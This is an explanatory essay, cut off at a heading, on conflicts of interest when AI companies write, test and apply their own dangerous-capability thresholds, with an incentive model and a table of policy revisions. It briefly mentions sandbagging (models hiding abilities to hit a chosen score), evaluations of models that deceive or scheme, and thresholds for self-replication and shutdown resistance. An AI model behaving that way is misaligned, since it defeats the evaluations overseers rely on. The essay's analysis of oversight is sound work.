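# Conflicts of interest in setting and judging dangerous-capability thresholds for AI

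## Capability thresholds and who sets, tests and applies them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, answer scientific questions, operate a computer and do much else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known companies that build them. Some of the abilities that make these models useful also make them dangerous, since a model that helps a student troubleshoot a laboratory procedure can help someone else prepare a pathogen. Companies have responded by publishing safety frameworks, policies that list the abilities they consider dangerous and the protections they will add once a model has them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists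 twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which use capability thresholds.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards or other action. Safeguards are protections such as filters that block dangerous answers, checks on who may use a model, and security against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A determination is the decision whether a model has crossed a threshold. Usually the company that built the model writes the threshold, runs the tests and makes the determination, and it also earns money by releasing the model.

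### A plain threshold and a hard one

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level for biological and chemical capability when it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and "counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar level for people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, and adds that the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

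The wording suggests an experiment in which some novices get the model, others get only the older tools, and testers compare how far each group gets. Testers can't let the volunteers finish a real weapon, so they measure stand-ins. OpenAI asks its models about five stages of the work, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and checks whether a model can use tools such as online ordering for materials. Someone then has to decide how good the answers must be before the help counts. OpenAI puts no number on "meaningful", and Anthropic puts none on "significantly help", so applying even the plain threshold takes a good deal of judgment.

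A threshold for speeding up AI research is harder to define. The worry is that models which do the work of AI researchers could produce better models faster than people can find and fix the dangers. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI makes two years' normal progress in one year and automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency of algorithms, a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). To apply this second test, someone has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, and then separate the effect of automation from that of more staff and more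 computers.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The top level, Critical, requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. If automation tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic's models could cross Anthropic's threshold while OpenAI's models fell short of the speed requirement for Critical. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the fivefold figure as too permissive, and objects that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months". The objection about generations is slightly harsh because OpenAI does give one example (from its o1 model to o3), but testers cannot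 tell from one example how to treat later models.

Developers have already placed models that look alike from outside on different sides of this threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI rated its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, as below High (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) announced in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. This was a rule-out, a determination that the evidence is strong enough to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold. In the same notice Anthropic conceded that confident rule-outs were becoming harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like".

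### Risk thresholds, safeguard requirements and legal triggers

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk threshold in terms of how likely and how severe a harm is. A made-up example would be a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. The risk from a given capability depends on who can use the model and what protections surround it, so a company can accept that its model is able to help a novice and still argue that the risk is low. In practice, capability thresholds and risk thresholds overlap. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, but the one for weapons is partly about risk, because it concerns, as METR quotes it, help to actors with low to medium resources that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Schuett and colleagues also warn that some practitioners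 use the term "capability threshold" to include the matching safeguards.

A safeguard requirement is what the company must do once a model crosses the threshold, and the company can change it without changing the threshold. At OpenAI, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI's written rule is to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards a Critical model needs. For its basic weapons threshold, Anthropic lists filters on the model's inputs and outputs, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, and bounties for people who find ways around them. Anthropic also publishes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry alongside its own plans, but states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

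Legal thresholds use quantities that are easier to measure than capabilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. California's Senate Bill 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds determine which companies and models a law covers, but they give little indication of whether a model can help to build a weapon. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts widely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

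Lawmakers have mostly let the companies their laws cover set their own capability thresholds. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework describing how they define and assess their own thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to meeting the AI Act, define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for these legal duties in May and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

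### Five tasks behind every determination

Every determination involves five tasks: writing the threshold, choosing the test, running it, interpreting the result and deciding what follows. A different person or body could do each task, and whoever does one can change the outcome without changing how the others are done.

The effect of a threshold depends partly on the tests used to apply it. OpenAI screens models with automated evaluations and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. A more lenient cutoff would let more capable models pass without any change to the written policy. OpenAI can follow these evaluations with slower work, such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, which leaves the choice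 to those assessing the model at the time.

A model's score also depends on how hard testers try to bring out its abilities, including which tools they supply, how many attempts they allow, and whether they use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI therefore treats any single result as a lower bound. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model answer several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, which may well be right, but it was assessing its own tests.

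The case of Astra, an OpenAI model with strong hacking abilities, shows how a developer interprets test results and acts on them. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that after several days of internal tests and expert assessments the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. That is weaker than finding that Astra had reached it, which OpenAI concluded on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, after more testing. While still uncertain, OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training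 by trial and reward) on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The table gives the people who do each task at three companies.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the threshold | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI; its Safety Advisory Group approves the underlying accounts of how harm could happen | Google |
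| Choosing the test | Internal experts | Internal teams; the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper tests | Google |
| Running the test | Internal experts, with outside parties where Anthropic sees fit | Internal research teams, with outside parties in some cases | Mainly Google's own staff |
| Interpreting the result | Internal experts draft; CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final call | Safety Advisory Group | Google |
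| Deciding what follows | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the Board and the Trust must also approve | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight by a Board committee | Google |

Anthropic's column follows version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body Anthropic set up to elect part of its board. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to go ahead when its case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI's column follows its April 2025 framework, which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting. Its Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company.

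Who runs the tests at OpenAI is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. In both accounts, senior researchers lead work on separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI adds that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

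The evidence on Google is older and less detailed. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) objected that Google alone had decided how to determine its threshold for cyberattacks, whether a model had crossed it and how to respond. They were responding to Google's own disclosure that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning mark, so they were criticizing Google's sole control, not any concealment.

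### The outside bodies

Outsiders mostly help to run tests. Five bodies matter most here:

- METR measures how long and complex a task AI agents can finish on their own, and reviews companies' assessments of risk.
- Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive or scheme against the people they work for.
- SecureBio, an American nonprofit concerned with preventing pandemics, tests models' biological abilities and safeguards.
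- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for serious risks, often before release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Department of Commerce, tests models by agreement with companies and works on standards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside testing in more detail. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told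 OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The outside test therefore led OpenAI to change the model before release, but OpenAI itself still determined that GPT-6.2 Astra was High for biology.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate their agreement with 98 statements about thresholds on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds averaged 1.54, the second-highest score. The proposal that AI companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest, at −1.43, while the proposal that governments alone should set them averaged −0.42. These ratings are opinions and do not establish that any particular determination was wrong.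 The survey's list of key terms also did not define "conflict of interest", a phrase people use loosely.

The best-known definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the professional's role exists to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of a study. The secondary interest is often money, but it can also be promotion, reputation or loyalty. Thompson saw nothing wrong with most secondary interests unless they weigh more than they should in a decision.

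Michael Davis, a philosopher of professional ethics, put more weight on the relationship between the people involved. On Davis's account, a person or organisation has a conflict of interest when a relationship requires it to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf and it has a special interest that tends to interfere with that judgment. Without such a relationship, there is only self-interest. For example, a grocer who praises the shop's apples has a stake but no conflict, because nobody relies on the grocer for impartial advice about apples.

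OpenAI and Anthropic both ask outsiders to rely on their judgment, and in this respect they are more like the doctor than the grocer. OpenAI writes that accountability is necessary so that the public, governments and other companies can trust its adherence to its framework. Anthropic presents its policy as a way to make sure that its models' benefits exceed their costs for the world at large. A company could argue that its framework is voluntary and that it judges its models for its own purposes, but these statements count against that argument. In California, the reliance also has some legal backing, because the law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes.

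A person can have a conflict of interest and still be unbiased, correct and honest. A conflict makes biased judgment more likely, but it is not itself a bias. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high, its owner can subtract two kilos, but nobody knows how much to adjust the verdict of a person with a conflict, or whether to adjust it. Conflict also differs from error, since people with no stake in the outcome can make honest mistakes. Bad faith means knowingly giving a false judgment, which a person with a conflict may never do.

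Davis also distinguished actual, potential and apparent conflicts. A conflict is actual when the person must now make the judgment that the interest could affect, and potential when the interest and the relationship exist but the person does not yet have to make that judgment. It is apparent when there is no conflict but an outsider would have good reason to think there is one. Disclosure can clear up an apparent conflict by showing that the suspicion was mistaken, but it does not remove an actual one.

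Suppose a company scientist who interprets the biological tests of a new model sincerely believes that it is safe, but also holds shares that would probably lose value if the company delayed the release. She has an actual conflict of interest. She is not acting in bad faith, but the shares may still have influenced her judgment, because an interest can affect what a person finds convincing without her noticing. She would still have had a conflict even if the model later proved safe. If she sold the shares and nobody outside knew, the financial conflict would become only an apparent one, though her salary and career would still depend on the company.

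Whether her shares create a conflict depends on whom she is judging for. They do here because the public, as well as the company's shareholders, relies on her determination. If she owed her judgment only to the shareholders, her shares would bring her interests closer to theirs, and on Davis's account there would be no conflict. Anthropic applies much the same reasoning to the outsiders who review its risk reports, the periodic documents in which it argues how much risk its models pose. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. If the scientist's shares were in Anthropic, this rule would bar her from reviewing a risk report as an outsider, but as an employee she could help to write it.

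## What each party gains or loses when a threshold is judged crossed

A scientist who owns shares in her company would probably lose money if a determination delayed its model. She might also make money, because news of a crossing would suggest that the company has built something unusually powerful. Nearly everyone involved in a determination has some reasons to want a crossing declared and some reasons not to. Which reasons are stronger depends on the capability in question and on what the company must do after a crossing.

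### The company's stakes

A company that declares that its model has crossed a threshold may have to hold back the model, pay for new safeguards and turn away customers whose legitimate work a filter flags as dangerous. OpenAI accepted losses of this kind when it paused some work on Astra. In California, a crossing can also create legal duties, because a large developer must follow its published framework.

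Anthropic's disclosures to investors indicate how much money is at stake. In autumn 2026 the company had to publish its accounts as it prepared for its initial public offering. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this was about 47% more than in the previous quarter. A delayed release would not stop all of this income, because customers would keep paying for older models, but it could slow growth. Revenue rose by roughly $5.4 billion between the two quarters, so a delay that wiped out a tenth of such a rise would cost over $500 million.

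Meanwhile, Anthropic would still have to pay its bills. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), it has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. At the third quarter's rate, a year's revenue would be $68 billion. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, noted that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing one obligation could trigger defaults on others. Anthropic had already gone from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, traced the loss to computing power rented on short contracts.

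Anthropic could still afford to wait. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) counted $131 billion on hand, enough to cover nearly two years of those commitments at the current rate. A delay of a few months is more likely to set Anthropic back against its competitors than to make it insolvent.

A crossing can also help to sell a model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having its models do more and more of the work of building better ones. The company's AI research threshold measures progress toward the same goal. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. An investor who believes in the plan could take that as good news. A crossing for biological weapons is much less attractive,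 since hardly any customers want help with a pathogen and the resulting filters can hinder ordinary biologists. A crossing for hacking falls in between, because companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in their own systems.

A company that announces a dangerous capability of any kind may gain a reputation for candour, which helps it with recruits, regulators and cautious customers. The announcement may also prompt rules that the company already meets and its rivals do not.

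### Staff, investors, evaluators and governments

Staff with shares have much the same financial stakes as the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company, so a 1% change in its share price is worth $10 billion to its shareholders. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz) quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that the senior employees who drafted the policy are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. An employee with $20 million in shares would lose $1 million if the price fell by 5%. But safety staff may gain from a crossing, because it gives them a reason to ask for more people and authority.

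Investors want growth, and a crossing can threaten it or signal more of it. Someone who owns shares in several AI companies has less to fear from a delay at one of them, because the others may pick up its customers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less for that reason.

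An evaluator that finds a dangerous ability attracts attention and shows that its work matters, but it may annoy the company that gave it access. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who need continuous demand from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. A crossing gives a government early warning and a reason to regulate, but it can also slow an industry that the government wants to be ahead of its foreign rivals.

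| Party | Possible gains from a declared crossing | Possible losses from a declared crossing | Losses if a real crossing goes undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Publicity, credit for candour, a claim to have the strongest model, rules that burden rivals | Delay, safeguard costs, lost sales, legal duties | Lawsuits, penalties and lost trust |
| Staff | Influence for safety teams; higher share prices if investors see progress | Lower share prices, postponed projects | Reputation, savings held in shares, their own safety |
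| Investors | Evidence that the company's technology works | Slower growth | At most what they invested, plus their share of the public's harm |
| Evaluators | Attention, demand for more testing | Goodwill and perhaps future access | Credibility, if they tested the model |
| Governments | Early warning, grounds for regulation | Slower domestic industry, later access for their own agencies | Public safety, blame for failing to act |
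| General public | Protection before harm occurs | Later or more restricted access to useful models | Most of the harm |

### A small model of the decision

The last column of the table matters because the company judges whether a threshold has been crossed, but the public bears most of the harm if a crossing is missed. A simple numerical example, with all figures invented, illustrates the consequences.

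Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed costs the company $200 million in delay and safeguards, whether or not the model has crossed it. If the model has crossed it and the company does not declare it, the company later loses $1 billion and society as a whole loses $10 billion, including the company's loss. Assume that declaring the crossing prevents all of this harm and that only the company bears the cost of declaring.

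Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that the model has crossed. Staying silent costs the company *p* × $1 billion on average, so it does better to declare when

*p* × $1 billion > $200 million, which means *p* > 20%.

For society the calculation is

*p* × $10 billion > $200 million, which means *p* > 2%.

Now suppose the probability is 10%. Not declaring the threshold crossed costs the company $100 million on average, which is less than declaring would cost it. It costs society $1 billion on average, five times as much as declaring. The company would save money by not declaring even if it published its 10% estimate and every outside expert agreed with it, so the conflict of interest can exist without anyone lying or misreading a test.

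Next, suppose that declaring also brings the company $190 million from customers who are impressed by the announcement and switch from rivals. Society gains nothing overall from the switch, so its bar stays at 2%. The company's net cost of declaring falls to $10 million and its bar to 1%. It will now declare some crossings that society would rather it didn't, because the delay costs more than the small risk justifies.

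| Probability of a real crossing | Company with no benefit from declaring | Company with a $190 million benefit | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Stays silent | Declares | Stay silent |
| 10% | Stays silent | Declares | Declare |
| 30% | Declares | Declares | Declare |

In general, the company's bar is (*C* − *B*) / *L*, where *C* is the cost of declaring, *B* is the private benefit of declaring and *L* is the company's loss from a missed crossing. Society's bar is *C* / *S*, where *S* is the loss to everyone from a missed crossing. With these figures, the two bars match when the benefit is $180 million. At $100 million, the company's bar is still 10%, far above society's. Above $200 million, the company would declare even if it were certain that the model had not crossed the threshold. The company therefore over-declares only if its private benefit exceeds nine-tenths of the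 cost of declaring. A company that bore more of the total harm would over-declare for a smaller benefit.

Competition changes society's side of the calculation. If rivals would soon release similar models and cause three-quarters of the harm anyway, declaring would save society only $2.5 billion, and society's bar would rise to 8%. Companies often argue this way to explain why they should not stop alone. The argument narrows the gap in the example but does not close it, and it depends on the company's own guess about what its rivals will do.

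### The argument that companies understate danger

The case for expecting understatement has four premises:

1. Declaring a crossing costs the company time and money.
2. The company bears only part of the harm from a crossing that it misses.
3. The evidence is often ambiguous enough for honest experts to disagree.
4. People with a stake in ambiguous evidence tend to favour the reading that suits them.

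If all four are true, companies will fail to declare some crossings that an impartial judge would declare. In the model, this gap appears even without bias, because a company loses by declaring and bears only part of the harm from not declaring. Bias widens the gap, since a company that would declare at a 20% chance may talk itself into seeing a 25% chance as 15%.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested, so people with no connection to the company would bear part of a large enough loss.

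Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold, "whether intentionally or unintentionally". Thurnherr and colleagues describe one deliberate method, sandbagging, in which someone prompts or trains a model to hide an ability or to hit a chosen score. They also argue that the danger from a company's conflict of interest depends on how large the tested risk is and whether outsiders can verify the result.

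Other critics point to how companies have treated their promises. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in early 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment not to proceed where that would be dangerous, citing competition. In posts that Mowshowitz collected, Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, said he had long predicted that competitive pressure would erode such commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, said he had never had any faith in the policy. Habryka added that the commitments had given Anthropic's employees a "social license" to work there. He had also set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force Anthropic to pause, and the odds had fallen to about zero.

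These critics have good evidence that a company will relax what it must do after a crossing, but that is different from denying that a crossing happened. The market's low odds are also consistent with Anthropic's safeguards having kept up with its models. A weaker rule could lead companies to judge crossings more honestly, because declaring one would cost them less. In the model, a company that had to spend only $20 million after a crossing would declare at 2% instead of 20%, although cheaper safeguards would presumably prevent less harm.

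Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change at Anthropic, holds that the company had too little information to choose its old commitments well. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, said the company had misjudged how much government policy and cooperation between companies to expect. He added that the new commitments included more transparency that outsiders could verify. Companies do not always understate their models' capabilities, since some declare crossings, as OpenAI did with Astra. But people outside a company can count only the crossings it declares, so they can learn little from declarations alone about how many it missed.

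### The defence from reputation, liability and conviction

Defenders of the companies can accept the model's arithmetic but dispute its figures. They can argue that a missed crossing would ruin a company's reputation, expose it to lawsuits and horrify its staff, so the company would bear far more than a tenth of the harm. If the company's private loss in the model were $10 billion, its bar would be the same as society's.

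Reputation matters to a company that markets itself as careful. The website The State of AI describes a recruit named Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. But a missed threshold crossing damages a company's reputation only if someone finds out, and the company holds most of the evidence. Nolan also reports that Anthropic is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it, though this has not prevented a trillion-dollar valuation.

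Liability gives weaker protection than it may appear to. California's Senate Bill 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in as revenue in less than eight minutes during its third quarter. Lawsuits after a disaster could cost far more, but the victims would have to show what caused the harm, and the company might not be able to pay. The law on selling shares protects investors in particular. Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus to cover them.

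Employees' beliefs about AI risk can also affect how they judge a threshold. Many people at Anthropic believe that AI could be catastrophic, and Nolan noted that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. This belief gives them a strong reason to want accurate determinations. But it can also make a delay look dangerous if they think a less careful company would take the lead. In a post collected by Mowshowitz, the researcher David Dalrymple argued that racing was now the right move for most people alive, as well as for profit. An employee who agreed could lean toward "not crossed" in good conscience, without thinking about money. According to The State of AI, Coxon thought that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead.

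Anthropic has also tried to build the public interest into its structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), trustees with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of its board. A company owned by the seven founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters and no claim on profits. But Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. The trustees, who have the least money at stake, also do not make the routine judgments about whether a threshold has been crossed.

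### The argument that companies exaggerate danger

The opposite suspicion is that companies talk up the danger of their models because it pays. It too has four premises:

1. A claim that a model is dangerous is also a claim that it is powerful, which customers and investors value.
2. Open talk of danger sets a company apart as the responsible one.
3. Fear leads to rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones.
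4. A false alarm costs little, because outsiders can rarely check it.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulation that favoured it. A month later Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that Anthropic was scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Both men had interests of their own, since Sacks was a technology investor and Meta had released its models openly. The State of AI makes a milder charge, describing talk of existential risk as an unusually cheap way for Anthropic to distinguish its products, at least until the company filed to sell shares.

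The same website argues that the prospectus is different because Anthropic is legally liable for what it says there. This is partly right, since companies can be sued for misleading investors. But companies usually get into trouble for the risks they leave out of a prospectus, so they have reason to list every risk they can think of. Mills reported that Anthropic's risk section ran to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the document played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Studying what companies write is unlikely to settle the dispute when readers disagree this much about the tone of one document.

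Candour about safety also has drawbacks for developers that critics tend to leave out. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its views on safety could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation. The claim about disproportionate regulation is doubtful in California, where small rivals escape the heaviest duties. Stricter rules might still hurt developers who publish their models' weights, because they cannot withdraw a model once others have copied it.

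### Evidence that could tell them apart

Companies could understate some threshold crossings and exaggerate others. In the model, both come from the same calculation with different private benefits, and those benefits probably vary by capability. A company might be slow to declare a crossing for biological weapons, where it gains little, and quick to declare one for AI research, where investors may welcome it. Testing this would therefore require comparing determinations for each capability rather than asking whether a company is honest in general.

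The most direct test of whether companies understate or exaggerate their models' abilities would be for outsiders to examine the same models with the same access as the company. The outsiders should find crossings that the companies ruled out if companies understate, and should often fail to find abilities that the companies declared if they exaggerate. The outsiders would have to publish all their results, because a company that could choose which ones to publish could produce either pattern.

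Counting false alarms would be a poor test. In the model, society wants a declaration whenever the chance of a crossing is above 2%. If a company made fifty declarations at just over that level, all fifty would be right to make, even though about forty-nine would turn out to be unnecessary. Researchers would need to know the probability the company assigned at the time and check how often models with that probability had crossed.

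A company's actions after a declaration are more informative. A company that only wants publicity has no reason to accept a long delay or restrict its own researchers, so OpenAI's pause on some Astra work is hard to explain as marketing alone. Timing could also help. Repeatedly ruling out a crossing just before product launches would suggest understatement, while declarations clustered around share sales or votes on new laws would suggest exaggeration. A few such coincidences would prove little, because companies regularly launch products and lobby legislators.

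Internal records could distinguish bias from a deliberate choice. Suppose a company's scientists estimated a 15% chance that a model had crossed a threshold, and the company's leaders then announced that the evidence ruled this out. The records would show that the leaders had overridden the estimate. If the scientists had sincerely estimated 1% and outside testers later found the ability easily, the estimate itself would be at fault, and an investigation looking only for dishonest executives would miss the error.

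## How companies have revised their own thresholds

A company whose model is close to a threshold can also rewrite the threshold. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI replaced its 2023 Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again. Google DeepMind published three versions of its Frontier Safety Framework between May 2024 and September 2025.

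A revision loosens a policy if it lets the company proceed with less protection or less checking than the old wording required, and tightens it if it requires more. Many revisions do both, so the labels in the table are judgments about their overall effect.

The companies approve their own revisions, and no regulator or outside evaluator had to agree to any change in the table. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 critique, shows that this rule dates back at least to version 2.0, and it remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For Anthropic's versions 3.2 to 3.4, the fourth column gives the time to 15 July 2026, the cut-off date for the company's next risk report.

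| Version | Main changes | Direction | Nearby release or assessment | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Pledges to pause if safeguards fall behind | First version | Two months before Claude 2.1 | To prepare for risks that did not exist yet |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Turns the self-replication trigger into a checkpoint; adds an AI research threshold; replaces preset tests with argued cases | Mixed, mostly looser | One week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fixed methods go out of date |
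| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold; ends the promise to define the next level's tests early | Mixed | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 | Thresholds do not come in neat levels |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the security standard | Looser | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | The main dangers do not come from insider theft |
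| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the pledge and the lower AI research threshold; adds risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on safeguards, tighter on disclosure | Under three weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 | One company cannot keep risk low alone |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold | Clearer, slightly looser | Same month as Claude Mythos Preview | Readers found the wording ambiguous |
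| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve reviewers | Tighter | Eleven weeks before the cut-off | No separate reason |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons | Mixed | Seven weeks before the cut-off | To match the danger of concern |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Adds a second comparison to the AI research threshold; shows unredacted reports to fewer staff; discloses redactions | Mostly looser | One week before the cut-off | To capture the start of rapid self-improvement |
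| OpenAI, December 2023 | Tracks cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy | First version | Five months before GPT-4o | To guide decisions on dangerous models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Drops persuasion; adds a clause on rivals | Mostly looser | One day before o3 and o4-mini | To focus on severe, measurable harms |
| Google DeepMind 1, May 2024 | Sets its first Critical Capability Levels | First version | Days after Gemini 1.5 Flash | To detect dangers before they arrive |
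| Google DeepMind 2, February 2025 | Adds security levels and deceptive models; ties its measures to rivals' conduct | Mixed | One day before the wide release of Gemini 2.0 | Experience and outside advice |
| Google DeepMind 3, September 2025 | Adds manipulation and resistance to shutdown; reviews large internal uses | Tighter | Eight weeks before Gemini 3 Pro | New research on these risks |

### Anthropic's first rewrite

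In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. One trigger for stronger safeguards was a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Under version 2.0, a model with this ability would get more testing but no longer automatically get stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now thought the abilities described did not require ASL-3.

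Anthropic also stopped relying on tests that it specified in advance. From version 2.0, it had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This is stricter in principle, because the company cannot simply wait for a test to fail, but it also lets the company decide how strong the case must be.

In two of the changes, Anthropic relaxed a rule after breaking it in a small way. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In one area, its testers had not designed the evaluations to show the required safety margin, equal to a sixfold increase in scale, and the company replaced the figure with a more general requirement. Both changes had respectable reasons, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could reliably say what a sixfold increase would do.

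### Two revisions before Claude Opus 4

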